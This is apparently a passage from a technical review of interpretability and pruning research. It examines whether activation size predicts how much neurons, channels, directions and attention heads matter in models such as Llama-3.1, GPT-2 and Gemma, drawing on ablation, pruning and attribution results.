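| Channel | u at each token | s at each token | Average u² | Average s² | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 0.2, 0 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 10, 0 | 0, 0.2 | 50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A and B have the same average activation and the same average sensitivity, but B is active only where it makes no difference. C has the smallest activations of the three when active but the highest score.

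In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring 1% of channels in a layer typically account for 58.7% of that layer's total score. Cherilyn and Safaai call these channels supernodes. They compared them with the 1% of channels that have the largest activations. Only 5.4% of the channels in either set were in both. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figure was 8.4%.

An overlap of 5.4% means about 15 of the 143 supernodes in a layer are also among the 143 most active channels. Two random sets of that size would share one or two. Picking channels by activation size therefore finds supernodes much better than chance, but misses nine out of ten. Across all channels, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.26. The length of the column v_i has practically no correlation with the loss score (−0.003).

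The loss score also depends on the text used to compute it. When Cherilyn and Safaai computed it separately on Wikipedia text, web pages, code and scientific papers, the sets of supernodes overlapped by only about 6% on average. That is about as small as the overlap between supernodes and the most active channels. Some of the variation may be noise, because the scores come from only 64 sequences of 512 tokens, but channels probably also differ in which texts they matter for. Sets chosen by activation size were 3.7 times as stable across the four kinds of text.

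Ablations confirm that the supernodes matter as a group. Removing half of all channels, supernodes first, raised perplexity from 6.2 to about 812,000, while removing the half with the lowest loss scores raised it to 55.8. Replacing supernode activations with their averages was also catastrophic, so the damage doesn't come only from losing a constant offset. Doing the same to randomly chosen channels had almost no effect. But Cherilyn and Safaai didn't try it on the most active channels, so the experiment can't show whether the model could do without those.

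### A large gradient with little damage

Gradient-based importance scores can also be wrong. In Lee's experiments on Gemma 4 12B, zeroing the MLP outputs of layers 19–21 at image tokens did little damage, yet these MLPs greatly amplified the gradient passing back through them. From layer 21 back to layer 11, the gradient grew 21-fold in the median prompt and 206-fold in the most extreme one. When Lee blocked the path through these MLPs, the growth fell to about 7-fold.

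Much of the enlarged gradient was unrelated to the lesion the model was meant to find. In the prompt with the largest gradient, one image token, a dark patch near the border of the scan, accounted for 54% of the gradient's squared length at layer 11.

A component can have a steep gradient even if removing it does little damage. For example, 0.01·sin(1000v) has slopes of up to 10, but removing it never changes the result by more than 0.01. Its slope also reverses when v moves by about 0.003. Something similar may happen in Gemma, because random noise of about one part in 10,000 in every layer's output substantially changed the direction of most of the gradients Lee tested. A gradient-based score could therefore badly overrate these MLPs.

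### Variance in the residual stream

Salfati tested whether GPT-2 needs mainly the directions along which its residual stream varies most. This experiment concerns directions in the stream, not the outputs of particular layers, and it comes from a company preprint that measured perplexity on only 16 samples of text. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance. Salfati kept the top few, discarded the rest of the stream in blocks 3–8, and measured perplexity:

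| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |

Discarding 0.1% of the variance tripled GPT-2's perplexity, so the model must rely on information in directions where the residual stream hardly varies. Salfati didn't test whether the model also needs the eight high-variance directions, which would have meant removing those eight and keeping the other 760.

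The first token may explain much of this result. Salfati found that two directions account for 90% of the variance after block 3. If a massive activation makes the first token's vector 50 times as long as the others, that vector accounts for about 91% of the total squared length in a 256-token chunk. The top directions would then mostly describe the first token, and keeping only them would discard most of what distinguishes the other tokens. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would show how far variance and importance differ among the remaining tokens.

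Salfati explains the damage with a formula in which a direction's importance is its variance times the model's sensitivity to it. Adding small amounts of noise to GPT-2's stream showed roughly equal sensitivity in all 768 directions. Under the formula, if sensitivity is equal everywhere, importance is as concentrated as variance, not spread broadly as Salfati concludes. Eight directions should then have been nearly enough, but the projection experiment showed that they were not.

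A further test, on Mistral 7B, found a 4% overlap between the 128 directions with the most variance and the 128 that best predict the last block's output. Two random sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 3%, since the stream has 4,096 coordinates. But the low overlap is less surprising than it sounds, because the method for finding predictive directions (canonical correlation analysis) first puts all directions on the same scale, which largely removes the effect of size by design.

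### Attention heads in Gemma 4 31B

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, compared activation norm with the damage from zeroing for each of the 32 attention heads in one layer of Gemma 4 31B. That layer was the fixed core of an agent trained to move cubes in a robot simulation. The intact agent succeeded in 63.3% of 30 trials. Zeroing a single head lowered success by 25.9 percentage points on average, though the drop varied widely between heads.

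Activation norm did not significantly predict these differences (p = 0.18). A regression on four properties of each head, including this norm and the size of the head's output weights, explained only 15% of the variation.

Head 28 lowered success by 53.3 points. The three heads closest to it in activation norm lowered success by an average of only 18.9 points, while the three closest in output-weight size lowered it by an average of 45.6. This is weak evidence that output-weight size is the better guide, because the second average comes from only three heads, two of which lowered success more than head 28 did and one of which lowered it far less. In the regression, output-weight size was no more significant than activation norm.

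These data are too noisy to rule out a real relationship. With 30 trials, a success rate of 63% has a standard error of about 9 points, and with 32 heads even a simple correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. The regression also included how much each head's norm varies. The same three heads were closest to head 28 on both measures, so the two may overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects.

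Bektursun's activation norm also seems to measure a head's result before the output weights multiply it. If so, it corresponds to the size of the hidden activations u in an MLP, not to the size of the vector m that enters the stream. A fairer test of magnitude would use the length of the vector each head adds to the stream.

### Long outputs that mainly change confidence

Entropy neurons are hidden neurons, mostly in the last MLP layer, that write long vectors with almost no direct effect on the logits. These vectors still lengthen the final residual stream, so normalization shrinks everything else in it and the model's predictions become less confident.

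Suppose the part of the final stream that the readout uses has length 8, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 6 at right angles to it, so the stream's total length is 10. If the top token leads its only rival by 4 logits, removing the neuron shortens the stream to 8 and raises the lead to 5.

| | Lead | Loss when the top token is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss if right 95% of the time |
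|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the neuron | 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.218 |
| Without it | 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.257 |

Removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.04 but never changes the top token, so top-1 agreement stays at 100%. If the top token were right 99.5% of the time, the extra confidence from removing the neuron would be justified, and the loss would fall slightly. The neuron's output has the same length in both cases, so we can't tell from its length alone whether removing the neuron raises or lowers the loss.

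Entropy neurons are better evidence against judging importance by direct effects on the logits than against judging it by magnitude, because a longer vector still reduces confidence more. An experimenter who kept the original divisor during the ablation would find no damage.

### The case for magnitude

For Llama-3.1-8B, Cherilyn and Safaai needed 8 minutes on one GPU to collect activations and 15 to compute loss scores. The time saved is small for a job done once, but activation size also worked well as a pruning criterion in some of their tests. The table gives perplexity after they removed whole channels without retraining. Wanda, an existing method, multiplies each weight's size by the size of its input.

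| Model | Channels removed | Intact | Loss score | Activation size | Wanda | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 6.2 | 55.8 | 65.5 | 989 | 9,790 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30% | 2.79 | 6.23 | 8.81 | 8.96 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 2.79 | 10.7 | 26.8 | 15.4 | 123 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 2.79 | 36.3 | 421 | 349 | 14,061 |

In the 8B model, activation size did almost as well as the loss score, while random pruning gave a perplexity of about 17,400. In the 70B model, activation size fell well behind the loss score as the share of removed channels grew. Wanda does much better when it removes individual weights, as its designers intended. Removing half of the 8B model's MLP weights this way raised perplexity only to 9.3.

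Activation size can miss most supernodes and still prune the 8B model well because pruning requires finding channels that matter little, and a score can do that without ranking the most important channels correctly. Channels with small activations also tend to add short vectors to the residual stream, so removing many of them together disturbs it less. The supernodes can't all be indispensable, since pruning by activation size removed 897 of the model's 4,576.

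Cherilyn and Safaai also give a weaker argument for activation size. They pruned the 70B model by loss score while protecting either the supernodes or the most active channels, and perplexity was 10.71 both times. They infer that protecting the most active channels is a good substitute for protecting the supernodes. But in the 8B model, protecting random channels worked just as well. Pruning by loss score already spares the supernodes, so the choice of protected set makes almost no difference at this level of pruning.

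If a neuron's activation is zero at some token, the neuron adds nothing to the layer's output there, so skipping it can't change the prediction. ReLU produces many such zeros. Sparse activation saves computation by skipping these neurons, with a separate selection for each token because a neuron that is inactive at one token may be essential at the next. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (2026), Song, Yin and colleagues tested how far this method extends to neurons whose outputs are small but not zero.

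OPT-6.7B, an older model with ReLU, lost less than 5% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday physics when more than 60% of its neurons were skipped by activation size. Llama-3-8B and Phi-2, which have almost no activations of exactly zero, both lost a lot of accuracy with fewer than 20% of neurons skipped.

Redundancy may explain part of the difference, since Song, Yin and colleagues describe OPT as highly over-parameterized. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for weight size in small MLPs. In networks with about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, weight size was almost uncorrelated with importance. The correlation was stronger in larger networks, perhaps because a few neurons came to dominate and developed large weights while the rest became dispensable.

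The alternative to size is attribution, which uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output. The simplest version multiplies a neuron's gradient by its activation, the first-order estimate again. Song, Yin and colleagues compared it with size on TruthfulQA, where models write answers to questions. They scored the answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference answers:

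| Model | All neurons | Size, 90% active | Gradient × output, 90% active | Size, 50% active | Gradient × output, 50% active | Corrected score, 50% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 24.0 | 31.4 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| MobiLlama-0.5B | 5.5 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.5 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 24.5 |

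Choosing neurons by the gradient estimate worked better than choosing them by size in three of the four models when 90% of neurons were active, but choosing by size worked better in all four when half were active. This makes sense because a first-order estimate is most accurate for small changes, and skipping half the neurons also changes how much the others matter. Small differences in the table mean little, since Phi-2 scored slightly higher with 50% of neurons chosen by size than with 90%.

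The corrected score did best with half the neurons active. It adds a term meant to allow for dependence between layers:

```
corrected score = x·g + ½ · |x| · ‖g of the whole layer‖
```

Here x is a neuron's activation and g its gradient. The last factor is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction is the neuron's activation size times a constant. The best attribution method in this comparison therefore depends heavily on magnitude.

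The corrected score seems to depend almost entirely on size. Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons in each MLP layer, so a typical neuron's gradient is only about 1% of the length of the whole layer's gradient. For such a neuron, the first term of the formula changes the score by about 2%, so ranking by the corrected score should give nearly the same order as ranking by size. Yet with half of the MLP neurons active and attention unchanged, Phi-2 scored 33.2 when neurons were ranked by the corrected score and 24.1 when they were ranked by size. The formula alone doesn't explain this gap, which could come from a few neurons with unusually large gradients or from a difference in how the two methods were implemented.

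Song, Yin and colleagues also tried one threshold for the whole model instead of one per layer. Separate thresholds always worked better, which they attribute to large differences in activation size and gradients between layers. Cherilyn and Safaai likewise chose supernodes within each layer because the scale of the scores differs by layer. A small activation can be a reasonable sign that a neuron matters less than others in its layer, but these results give little reason to rank layers or depth zones by output size.
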